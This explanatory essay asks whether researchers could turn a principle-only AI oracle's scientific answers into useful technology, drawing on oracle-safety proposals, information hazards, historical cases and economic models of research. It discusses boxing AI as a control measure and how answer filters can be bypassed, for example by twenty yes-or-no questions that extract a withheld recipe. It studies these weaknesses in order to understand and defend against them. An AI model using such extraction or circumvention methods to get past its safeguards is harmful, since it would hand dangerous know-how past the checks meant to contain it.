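# Could people put a superhuman answerer's scientific principles into practice?

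## A superhuman answerer that gives principles but not recipes

An answerer is an AI system that only answers questions. Most writers on AI safety call such a system an oracle. Some of them have favoured it as a design for AI that surpasses people at science, because a system that cannot send messages, buy materials or run machines has fewer ways to do damage. Its answers would still carry some danger, since anyone who reads a correct answer can act on it. One way to reduce that danger would be to have the answerer explain scientific principles but withhold instructions that a reader could simply carry out. Whether such a system would be worth having depends on which medicines, materials and machines human researchers could derive from the principles, and how many years the work would take.

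The word "oracle" has a different sense in the philosophy of science. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for opaque algorithms that predict accurately without offering a theory. Its best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An answerer in the safety sense would both predict and explain.

### Why build a system that only answers

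*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is an early and much-cited paper on oracles, AIs that only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason why AI should stop at the human level, and they feared that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Researchers had found it harder than expected to give such a system safe goals in general, so the three examined restricting what it does. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous and hard to control.

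The most developed current proposal is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. Their system has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities and controls what the generator may output. They also rework the training data so that, for example, "the Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a record that Ptolemy wrote this, and the model has to infer whether it is true. During training, the estimator gets no signal about how its predictions affect the world, which should keep it from learning to favour some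 outcomes. The work is still in progress. The scheme relies on the model's answers to counterfactual questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to evaluate those answers accurately is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue at greater length for the same design. They foresee three uses for it: speeding up the work of human scientists, in healthcare among other fields; checking the actions of AI agents; and helping to build more capable AI safely. A commenter under their online summary doubted that answering and acting are so distinct, because a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves". Bengio and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask what to do to reach some goal and report what happened, and that the loop as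 a whole would then behave as an agent.

Their example of such a goal is a dangerous new weapon. The answerer's motives hardly matter in this case, because even a perfectly honest and indifferent system would have given a person something they could not have invented. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this worry in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he also asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and warn the person asking.

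Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI, and they would restrict access to it. Members of the public could ask only factual questions, not questions about how an agent would behave (their example is what an expert chemist would do to make LSD). Another instance of the system would screen out questions whose answers seemed likely to cause serious harm. These filters sort questions by type and expected harm, but a filter could also sort answers by how general they are.

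### Idea hazards, data hazards and a possible rule

Such sorting is based on the distinction between data hazards and idea hazards in Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Both are information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the risk comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. In an idea hazard, the risk comes from a general idea, without a detailed specification.

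A principle-only answerer would explain principles and withhold recipes. A principle is a general statement of how something works, from which people might derive applications. A recipe is a set of instructions specific enough for a competent person to follow without further invention. The answerer would avoid most data hazards but accept idea hazards, on the assumption that the missing detail is hard to supply and that most people who intend harm would fail to supply it.

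Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He writes that the idea of a fission bomb "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires", and that sometimes just knowing something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. Withholding recipes protects little if readers can easily work them out from the principles, but if that step is very hard, the principles are of little use to anyone. The design therefore makes sense only where honest researchers can take that step much more easily than people who plan harm. That is plausible for work that needs large, open laboratories and many specialists, but less so for work that a small skilled group could do.

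The principle-only answerer appears to be a hypothetical design that no one has proposed in print. The most similar existing rule is for ordinary chatbots. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle requests that could serve good or bad ends. The model may answer in full, offer high-level guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. In training, the reward for each answer to a safety-related request is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is.

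OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among the answers that broke the safety policy, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's and 42.7 per cent of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm. But the two models differ in much besides their safety training. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, GPT-5's method matched refusal training on safety for these prompts and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. So a general answer can be more useful than a refusal, with no visible loss of safety. However, the graders rated only the text of the answers, not what a user could make with them.

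Later results are less encouraging about generality as a safeguard. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models 115 sets of matched prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. On the ambiguous prompts, a language model acting as judge marked 58 per cent of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52 per cent of the direct ones. It marked 19 per cent unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that concretely. Models were also less consistently safe when asked for an explanation than when asked for a procedure. These figures are evidence against treating general wording as a sign of safety. But they cannot show that making a given answer more general makes it worse, because the models chose how to answer and may have kept to generalities on the most dangerous prompts. Uppaal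 and colleagues suggest that an abstract answer can still expose useful mechanisms and weak points.

The difficulty also appears in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how language models answer people who seek information. Its grading rules pass an explanation that leaves a bad actor to supply every key step, but fail a partial recipe or harmful content precise enough to narrow the search substantially. A good principle helps researchers largely by narrowing their search, so a grader who applied these rules strictly would fail the most informative principles on any dangerous subject.

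*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a narrower policy than withholding all recipes. It calls for proportionate controls on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures, checks on users, and screening by the firms that supply materials and synthesis. Most recipes would remain available. The argument for withholding all of them is that nobody may be able to identify the dangerous ones. When the answerer knows far more chemistry than its overseers, they could read every line of a procedure and still not know what it would produce.

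### A harmless example: superconductivity at room temperature

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). Physicists have long sought a material that would superconduct at room temperature (about 300 kelvin) and ordinary pressure. Such a material could allow power lines that lose no energy to resistance and strong magnets that need no refrigeration.

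Suppose researchers ask a principle-only answerer how to make a room-temperature superconductor. It might describe a mechanism that keeps electrons paired at 300 kelvin and a condition the material must meet, such as a minimum ratio between two measurable energies. A recipe would name the compound and explain how to synthesize it, including the starting powders, their proportions, the furnace temperature, the pressure and the cooling rate. Some answers would fall in between, such as "look among the layered oxides of nickel", which doesn't specify a compound but could save a laboratory years of work.

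Physicists have been in a similar position before. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the theory that their colleagues still accept for conventional superconductors, in which vibrations of the crystal lattice bind electrons into pairs. In its simplest form the theory gives the critical temperature as

Tc ≈ 1.13 × Θ × exp(−1/λ)

Here Θ, the Debye temperature, measures how fast the lattice can vibrate, and λ measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. A chemist can see from the formula that a stiff lattice of light atoms and a large λ would raise the critical temperature, but not which compound has them. The critical temperature is also very sensitive to λ. With Θ at 300 kelvin, a λ of 0.2 gives a critical temperature of about 2 kelvin, and a λ of 0.3 gives about 12. In 1957 nobody could come close to calculating λ that accurately for an untried compound,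 so researchers went on making materials and measuring them.

The 1957 theory gave a correct and widely accepted principle, but it left the choice of material open for decades. Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but a Japanese group did not report until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 kelvin. It does so by the lattice mechanism the theory describes. The theory did not lead to the copper-oxide superconductors, which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered in 1986, and most physicists doubt that lattice vibrations alone can explain them. A superhuman answerer might state a condition far easier to check than the size of λ, which could make the search much shorter.

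### From answer to benefit

Between an answer of this kind and a working power line lie comprehension, operationalisation and deployment.

Comprehension means grasping a principle well enough to explain it and draw correct consequences from it. Kaiser and colleagues adopt a similar test from the philosophy of science, by which a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A physicist who understood the new mechanism could say roughly how the critical temperature would change if someone squeezed the crystal or swapped in a heavier atom. Kaiser and colleagues add that people accept a new concept only when it refers to or modifies concepts they already have, as Einstein's space-time drew on the older ideas of space and time. The inner workings of the theorist, human or machine, do not matter so long as it shares enough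 concepts with its readers. Comprehension can therefore fail when too many unfamiliar concepts separate the principle from what readers know. It can also fail less visibly, when researchers learn to use a formula and mistake that for understanding it.

Operationalisation means turning a principle into a working recipe, device or treatment. For the superconductor, someone has to find candidate compounds, make samples pure enough to test, and work out whether a sample failed because of the compound itself or because of how the laboratory prepared it. The condition may be one that no instrument can measure, or the only compounds that meet it may decompose in air.

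Much depends at this stage on what researchers already know. Absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, depends on prior knowledge. The term comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied why some firms profit from outside research and others do not. A laboratory that has grown oxide crystals for twenty years would have far more absorptive capacity for this problem than one that has never owned a furnace.

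Some of that prior knowledge is codified, meaning written down in a form that others can read. This includes textbooks, patents, published syntheses and everything an answerer puts into words. Tacit knowledge is skill that its holders have not written down, or cannot, such as a crystal grower's sense of when a melt is about to go wrong. People acquire it mainly through practice and contact with those who have it. A principle-only answerer could supply much of a science's codified knowledge and still leave its readers to develop the tacit knowledge through laboratory work.

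Deployment, the step from a working result to wide use, can fail even when everyone understands the principle and the prototype works. The copper oxides are brittle ceramics, and manufacturers had to learn to make them into long, flexible tape before anyone could wind a magnet from them. A room-temperature superconductor could meet the same obstacle, or it could require a scarce element or cost more than the copper cable it was meant to replace. A new medicine would have to pass clinical trials.

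The translation lag is the time from the first statement of a principle to its first practical use. The main dispute is over how long this lag would be for an answerer's principles. It could change if AI assistants, separate systems that help people understand or apply a principle, took over part of the work. The most hopeful view is that principles are enough, because capable researchers who know how something works will soon find out how to make it. A more cautious view is that the benefits would come, but only after decades of work on materials, methods and skills. The most pessimistic view is that some benefits would never come, because people would fail to understand certain principles or would never find the recipes without help.

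## The view that principles are enough

The best-known statement of the hopeful view is *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report that asked for public funding of basic research. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war, sent it to President Truman in July 1945. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that it gives people general knowledge, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely answer any one of them, and that applied research then supplies the complete answers. This is close to the distinction between a principle and a recipe, and Bush expected researchers in industry and government to turn principles into recipes as a matter of course.

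Bush thought that nobody could predict which basic research would prove useful, but that some of it certainly would. By the same reasoning, an answerer could be worth having even if its principles led to no applications in most subjects. Bush also recalled that American inventors of the nineteenth century had advanced technology by building largely on the discoveries of European scientists. Researchers who got their principles from a machine would be in much the same position.

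Bush did not expect that arrangement to work again. He warned that a nation that relied on others for basic knowledge would progress slowly in industry, however skilled its mechanics. He added that the benefits of basic research reach some industries sooner than others and never reach some small firms. By his account, penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated its development. He was arguing for funding, and he asserted the link between basic research and later products without measuring it.

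### How much a principle can save

The search for a working material gives a more exact argument. Suppose there are N candidates, researchers can test r of them a year, and a principle leaves a fraction f still worth testing. The time they need to test everything that remains is

T = f × N / r

Testing a million candidates at 1,000 a year takes 1,000 years. A principle that rules out all but one candidate in 1,000 cuts this to one year. A principle that rules out all but one in ten cuts it to 100 years, still longer than anyone's career. Both principles could be true, and the second could be more profound, but a principle's value to the people searching depends on how many candidates it excludes.

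Several weak principles can together narrow the candidates as much as one strong principle. If three principles each leave one candidate in ten, and they exclude candidates independently, together they will leave one in 1,000.

The formula assumes that checking whether a candidate meets the condition takes no time. If researchers can check 100,000 candidates a year against the principle, checking a million takes ten years, and the search that should have taken one year takes eleven. If checking a candidate takes as long as making and testing it, the principle saves no time. The 1957 theory of superconductivity had this problem. The search also succeeds only if the right material is on the list and the laboratory recognises it. If a team spoils half its samples, it has only an even chance of finding the one working compound in a single pass through the list.

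### Knowing that it can be done

An answerer could also help by confirming that there is something to find. Suppose a research programme to make a new material would cost $100 million and success would be worth $1 billion. A sponsor who gives it a 5 per cent chance expects $50 million back and refuses to fund it. If a reliable answerer then states that the material exists, the sponsor might raise that estimate to 50 per cent and fund the programme. After a hundred bad samples, the researchers would also suspect their methods, whereas without the answer they might have given up on the idea.

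Bostrom used the fission bomb to show how dangerous such knowledge can be, but the bomb's history also shows how it can attract funding. *Piles of piles*, by the physicist B. Cameron Reed (2020), describes how American officials came to back the work. In June 1941 the committee that funded it granted $241,000, less than half of what its uranium section had requested. Bush, who ran the committee's parent agency by the end of that month, already knew that a British group called MAUD was concluding that a bomb was almost certainly feasible. MAUD's written report reached him later that summer, and Reed considers it the most important stimulus to the American project in those months apart from the reviews by the National Academy of Sciences. Bush described the report to President Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be made and at what cost. The report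 had more effect than the earlier news that the British thought a bomb was possible, but it also explained how a bomb would work and estimated how much uranium it would need.

### People as universal explainers

Neither argument helps if people cannot understand the principle. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that they always could. He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He also holds that all progress, practical as well as theoretical, comes from the search for good explanations. According to an online *Book Review* of his book, a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. Such an explanation would rule out a great deal, which is what a search needs.

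*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, derives the universality of people from the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what machines can compute. Deutsch takes the thesis to mean that a computer program can emulate the behavior of any physical object, including a brain. Any universal computer can run any program if it has enough memory and speed. If human minds are universal in the same way, a superhuman system might think faster and remember more, but it could not have a kind of understanding that people could never have. People can also add to their memory and speed with paper or computers.

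Deutsch applies this to practice as well. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that there are "no insuperable impediments to the creation of knowledge other than laws of physics". A recipe is also knowledge, so on this view people could eventually find any recipe that physics allows. Philosophers who believe in cognitive closure, a permanent limit on what human minds can grasp, reject the argument's first premise.

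Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't establish how long anything would take. A computer that does 1,000 operations a second can in principle do anything that a laptop doing 100 billion a second can, but it would need more than 11,000 years to finish what the laptop does in an hour. Summaries of his view tend to make people's ability conditional on time or other help. DYEL's *Universal explainers*, a short entry on a podcast's website, grants people this ability "given sufficient time and the right knowledge". Fourmilab's review of the book allows that people might have to build tools first, among them computers and perhaps descendants who surpass us intellectually. If universality depends on help of that kind, we can't infer from it what today's researchers could do with a principle in twenty years.

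A better reason to expect speed is that following an explanation is much easier than inventing it. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and students now learn its basics in a term. But physicists have been improving how they teach it for a century, and the first readers of a new principle would have no teachers or textbooks unless the answerer provided them.

### Asking again

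The answerer could provide a good deal of that help, because researchers could keep questioning it. Someone who misreads a dead theorist's paper may keep misreading it for years, and living scientists can be slow to notice their own mistakes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts that Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and believed he had made elements heavier than uranium, when he had actually split the uranium nucleus. Nobody realised this for about five years, and in the meantime Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the supposed new elements. If he could have described his puzzling results to an answerer, it could have replied that a heavy nucleus sometimes breaks into two lighter ones. He would then have known to look for elements from the middle of the periodic table.

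An answerer could also teach. If a chemist asked about the superconductor, it could start from concepts the chemist already has, set a problem, find the step where the chemist went wrong and explain that step in another way. It could say which measurement would distinguish the new mechanism from the old one, without naming a compound. Deutsch thinks that people learn an idea by guessing at its meaning and correcting their guesses. An answerer that replied within seconds would make those corrections very quick.

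But the same questioning could extract a recipe. A researcher could find the right compound among a million candidates with 20 yes-or-no answers, by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining list contains it. A principle-only answerer would therefore have to refuse questions about particular candidates, or at least limit them. Reasonable questions about failed experiments, such as "Why did my sample crack?", could also add up, and after fifty of them the researcher may have a complete set of instructions. So the answerer could explain the principle freely, but it would have to withhold some of the practical help that researchers would most want.

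### X-rays: three months

People have sometimes put a discovery to use very quickly. Critics reply that these people already had nearly everything else they needed. Each of the three cases below also began with a laboratory effect that others could repeat. A principle from an answerer might come without a demonstration.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays on 8 November 1895, and a Vienna newspaper carried the news on 5 January 1896. *Rectification* (Monville and Dondelinger, 2025) reports that in North America, Arthur Wright took an X-ray picture at Yale on 27 January, Edwin Frost used one for a medical diagnosis on 3 February, and a physicist and a doctor in Montreal used the rays to guide an operation on 7 and 8 February. *Wisdom from the past* (1971) reprints an 1896 review from a Bristol medical journal that already described the pictures as becoming "a recognised aid to medical diagnosis".

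Many laboratories already had the equipment: an induction coil to produce a high voltage, a Crookes tube (a glass vessel with almost no air in it) and ordinary photographic plates. In his 1896 article *Roentgen's Discovery*, Henry Cattell put the whole cost at no more than $50, so a hospital could pay for it without a grant. Physicists knew how to run the tubes, and surgeons knew what to do with a picture of a bullet. The setbacks were also short. On 15 February, the New York physicist Michael Pupin had no high-vacuum tube ready and got a poor picture of the lead shot in a lawyer's hand, but he took a clear picture four days later.

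However, people were mostly following a recipe. Röntgen described how to produce the rays in 84 words, a New York newspaper cut the description to 44, and American physicists did not need to wait for a translation of his paper. They had no settled theory to apply. *The Röntgen Ray*, an early account, records that physicists still disagreed about where in the tube the rays came from. An answerer that gave only principles would have withheld the 44 words. Doctors did work out the uses for themselves, though. Cattell knew that the rays pass through flesh more easily than through bone or metal, and foresaw from this simple fact that they would help to locate bullets and to tell fractures from dislocations.

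### Nuclear fission: four years

Fission is a better test because a general principle came first and the device required substantial invention. In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Niels Bohr brought the news to Princeton on 16 January 1939, and four American laboratories soon confirmed it. By April, physicists at Columbia University had published evidence that each split nucleus releases more neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

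Physicists in 1939 already had neutron sources and detectors, and Fermi had years of experience with uranium, but they lacked money and pure materials. The US Navy gave $1,500 in March 1939. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government had signed contracts for about $300,000, and the bomb project eventually cost nearly $2 billion. The work also took much trial and error. Reed counts about 90 "piles" (early reactors and the test assemblies that led to them) in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, some 60 of them in the United States.

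Progress toward a working nuclear reactor depended largely on materials. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 1.04, 100 neutrons become about 5,000 after 100 generations, but if it is 0.96, only about two remain. Impurities that absorb a few per cent of the neutrons can therefore determine whether a reactor works. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) records that k first rose above 1 in August 1942, when the laboratory received very pure uranium oxide. It reached 1.04, which left a small margin for the neutrons that would escape from a reactor of finite size.

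German physicists had the same principle and their programme began in April 1939, but they still had no self-sustaining reaction by the end of the war. Reed describes rival research groups, cuts in funding and Allied bombing. He also blames an error by Walther Bothe, who concluded in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, disagree and argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he could get. They think the Americans succeeded with graphite because they could make it from exceptionally pure petroleum coke, not because of any academic breakthrough. If so, Bothe would still have had no pure graphite even if an answerer had assured him that it would work.

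### Giant magnetoresistance: nine years

In 1988 Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany independently discovered giant magnetoresistance. In a stack of magnetic and non-magnetic metal layers, each only a few atoms thick, a weak change in magnetism can greatly change the electrical resistance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2007*, calls the effect a perfect tool for reading data from hard disks. IBM launched the first read head based on it in 1997.

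Giant magnetoresistance had little commercial value in the form its discoverers demonstrated. According to *IBM Deskstar 16GP Disk Drive*, a history of the first product to use the effect, their demonstration needed extremely strong magnetic fields, a temperature of about −267 °C and a film-making method unsuited to mass production. An IBM group under Stuart Parkin turned to sputtering, which knocks atoms off a target and lets them settle on a surface. According to the American Physical Society's *Giant Magnetoresistance*, the sputtered films were less uniform but far easier to make, and they showed a large enough effect at room temperature. Parkin's team made and tested some 30,000 combinations of metals and thicknesses. They knew from the principle to look among thin magnetic layers, and sputtering let them make samples fast enough to search the remaining possibilities.

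IBM also already had a product that could use the result. It had shipped disk drives with ordinary magnetoresistive heads since 1990, and as stored bits shrank, their signals weakened and the heads had to become more sensitive. The Computer History Museum's *1990* adds that Fujitsu, Hitachi and Hewlett-Packard developed magnetoresistive heads in 1994, and that an industry consortium led research on giant magnetoresistance. Lord Kelvin had discovered ordinary magnetoresistance in the nineteenth century, generations before anyone built a disk drive that could use it. Giant magnetoresistance reached disk drives in nine years because the factories, engineers and customers were already in place.

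These cases support the critics' explanation of the speed, but someone who holds the hopeful view can also use that explanation to support their own position. Unlike Kelvin, researchers with an answerer could choose their questions to suit the equipment they have. They could ask which principles a laboratory with ordinary furnaces could test this year, or which use materials that firms already make in bulk. Some problems may have no such principle. If the only mechanism for a room-temperature superconductor requires layers that no machine can yet deposit, researchers would have to develop the machine first.

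## The view that the benefits would come decades late

People who expect a long delay can accept that researchers would understand an answerer's principles, perhaps within weeks, but they doubt that this would save much time. Turning a new principle into a medicine that pharmacies can supply requires experiments that each take months, new instruments, official approval, and changes in how hospitals and factories work. If these steps account for most of the delay, even a perfect explanation will shorten it only a little.

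### Kelly on "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly made this case in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He was replying to people who expected an AI smarter than humans to solve every technical problem very quickly. In one of their scenarios, the AI learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it has the parts for a molecular machine that can build better machines. Kelly supposed that such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, and predicted that not much would happen the next day. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

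Part of his argument is that intelligence cannot make up for missing data. Nobody could find out how cells age by reading everything in print, because nobody has yet done the experiments that would settle it. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The answerer might likewise lack the evidence to state a correct principle of ageing.

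The rest of his argument, which is about time, applies even if all the answerer's principles are correct. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, at the pace of the cells.

Kelly expected AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would ask. But he didn't measure how much of scientific work is thinking. He wrote only that thinking is part of science, "maybe even a small part".

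### An invented timeline

Suppose a principle takes 30 years to become a widely used treatment. The figures below are invented to show how the argument works.

| Stage | Years now | With instant comprehension | With instant comprehension and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Design | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Successive experiments and tool-building | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Approval and spread | 6 | 6 | 6 |
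| Total | 30 | 26 | 18 |

If comprehension and design were instant, the remaining stages would take 18 years, so the treatment would arrive only 1.7 times as fast. An answerer that gave only principles would leave the design to people, so the treatment would still take 26 years if the answerer did nothing to shorten the later stages.

Extra staff would not shorten the 12 years of experiments much, because each step has to wait for the one before. A team that needs an animal with the disease has to breed one before it can test a compound, and it has to find a safe dose before it can treat patients. By contrast, laboratories can divide a list of a million candidate materials among themselves.

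The answerer would still be useful even with a long lag. If people would have needed another 50 years to discover the principle themselves, and the lag from principle to treatment were 26 years, the treatment would arrive in 26 years instead of 76.

### More ideas than anyone can develop

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman gave a more general reason to expect delay. He compared research to crossing existing plants to get new varieties. New ideas come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations rises very fast. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. Each pair takes effort to develop and may come to nothing. The number of pairs eventually outgrows the resources for developing them, even if those resources grow steadily. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to process ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth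 much more than the supply of ideas does.

If he is right, an answerer that produced a thousand new principles might mainly add to the ideas waiting to be developed. A field that can develop 20 ideas a year would still develop 20. It would gain if the new principles were better than the ideas it already had, or if they showed which of those ideas to drop, as in the search for a working material. But a full list of the ideas that work would be close to a set of recipes. Weitzman's argument is also purely theoretical, and it doesn't show that any field has reached the point where ideas are plentiful.

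### From a working product to wide use

Even a treatment that works helps few people until hospitals adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion through society. Diffusion may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms. In their view, it is limited by "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

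Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports two of their examples, self-driving cars and software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. The sepsis software looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Self-driving cars had to handle rare situations that engineers discovered only by putting cars on roads. In a set of slides, Narayanan describes this as a feedback loop in which developers need people to use a product before they can improve it.

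Narayanan and Kapoor write about the spread of AI, but products based on an answerer's principles could face the same obstacles. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, contrasts their account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. An answerer could supply theory in similar isolation, but engineers and doctors would still have to discover what goes wrong when people use products based on that theory.

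How long this takes depends a lot on the product. A pill that replaces an older pill requires little change in a hospital, and IBM's new read head fitted into disk drives the company already sold. But factory owners who adopted electric motors had to rearrange their buildings before they got most of the benefit. The decades-long delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is therefore more plausible for a new kind of power grid than for a better antibiotic.

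### Jones's model of research

These arguments don't show how much faster research would go if only the thinking became faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) presents an economic model for working this out. He treats research as a large set of tasks. For a cancer drug, these tasks include finding a mutation that drives the tumour, determining the structure of the relevant protein, finding a compound that disrupts the process, and testing it in cells, animals and people. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them, and a laboratory with a fixed budget uses whichever is cheaper for each. Machines in the model include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.

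The rate of progress depends on an average of what the tasks produce, and the type of average determines how strong the bottlenecks are. If two tasks each start with an output of 1 and one output grows without limit, their ordinary average also grows without limit. But their harmonic mean, which depends more on the smaller number, never rises above 2. Jones represents the type of average by a parameter θ, which is 1 for the ordinary average and −1 for the harmonic mean. Lower values of θ mean that the least productive tasks limit progress more.

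Now suppose machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. Jones shows that progress will at first become η times as fast:

η = [1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here s is the share of research spending that goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. Jones sets it at about a third, because labour accounts for around two thirds in American and OECD figures. When θ is −1, b is ½, and progress is about 1.7 times as fast if machines become 10 times as productive. A hundredfold improvement makes it 2.0 times as fast, and even an infinite improvement makes it only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes and buildings, the limit falls to 1.44 times.

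Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called the extra progress that comes from extra intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence". In this example, those returns are almost zero by the time machines are 100 times as productive.

Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people now do. With the same figures, infinitely productive machines that took over a quarter of those tasks would make progress up to 4 times as fast, and machines that took over 90 per cent would make it up to 225 times as fast. However intelligent the AI was, it would have to take over about half of people's tasks before progress could become 10 times as fast.

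Jones therefore expects the effect to vary by field. Superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. Drug development might speed up only modestly, because experiments make up much of the work. He notes that AlphaFold radically improved one important step in drug design but did not by itself speed up the whole process much.

The same equations give a rough limit on how much a principle-only answerer could speed up progress. Suppose a field spends a fraction x of its research budget on theory, and the answerer does all of that work instantly and at no cost. With θ at −1, progress becomes 1/(1 − x)² times as fast, which is about 1.2 times for a field that spends a tenth of its budget on theory and 1.8 times for one that spends a quarter.

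These results depend heavily on θ. Jones relies on an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. However, that study measured how different people's contributions combine with each other, and they may combine differently with the contributions of machines. If θ were −½, the limit of 2.25 would rise to about 3.4. As an example from economics, Jones says his computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not advanced at anything like that rate.

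The model may be too optimistic about delay in one respect. It leaves out the order in which tasks must be done, so in the model a laboratory can always overcome a slow task by spending more on it. Spending more can speed up chemical tests, which a laboratory can run on more machines, but not a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Even a modest acceleration could eventually make a large difference. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year would make living standards 50 times as high after 150 years. At 1.8 per cent, they would be about 15 times as high.

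### What biomedical researchers expect

Medicine is where many people hope for the largest benefits, and it has some of the slowest experiments. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or above 10 times. From the lower group, they estimated that current AI could make research tasks about twice as fast. From the higher group, they set the potential speed-up from future AI at 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. Many of the higher figures come from narrow tasks under good conditions, such as writing an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, which human editors report takes them 10 to 40 hours.

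They then applied these speed-ups to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the 12 physical months are biological waiting time that nobody can shorten. If all the other work goes twice as fast, the project takes 19.5 months. With the highest speed-ups for both kinds of work, it takes 3.6 months, nearly all of it waiting. With the highest speed-up for cognitive work alone, it takes 12.2 months. A principle-only answerer would save less time than this, because the cognitive work also includes designing experiments, analysing data and getting papers published.

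To find out what might prevent such gains, Hebenstreit and colleagues listed 12 possible limits from the literature and asked eight senior researchers to rate each one from "insignificant" to "crucial". Each researcher had led or coordinated a study published in a high-impact journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*, and rated the limits with that study in mind.

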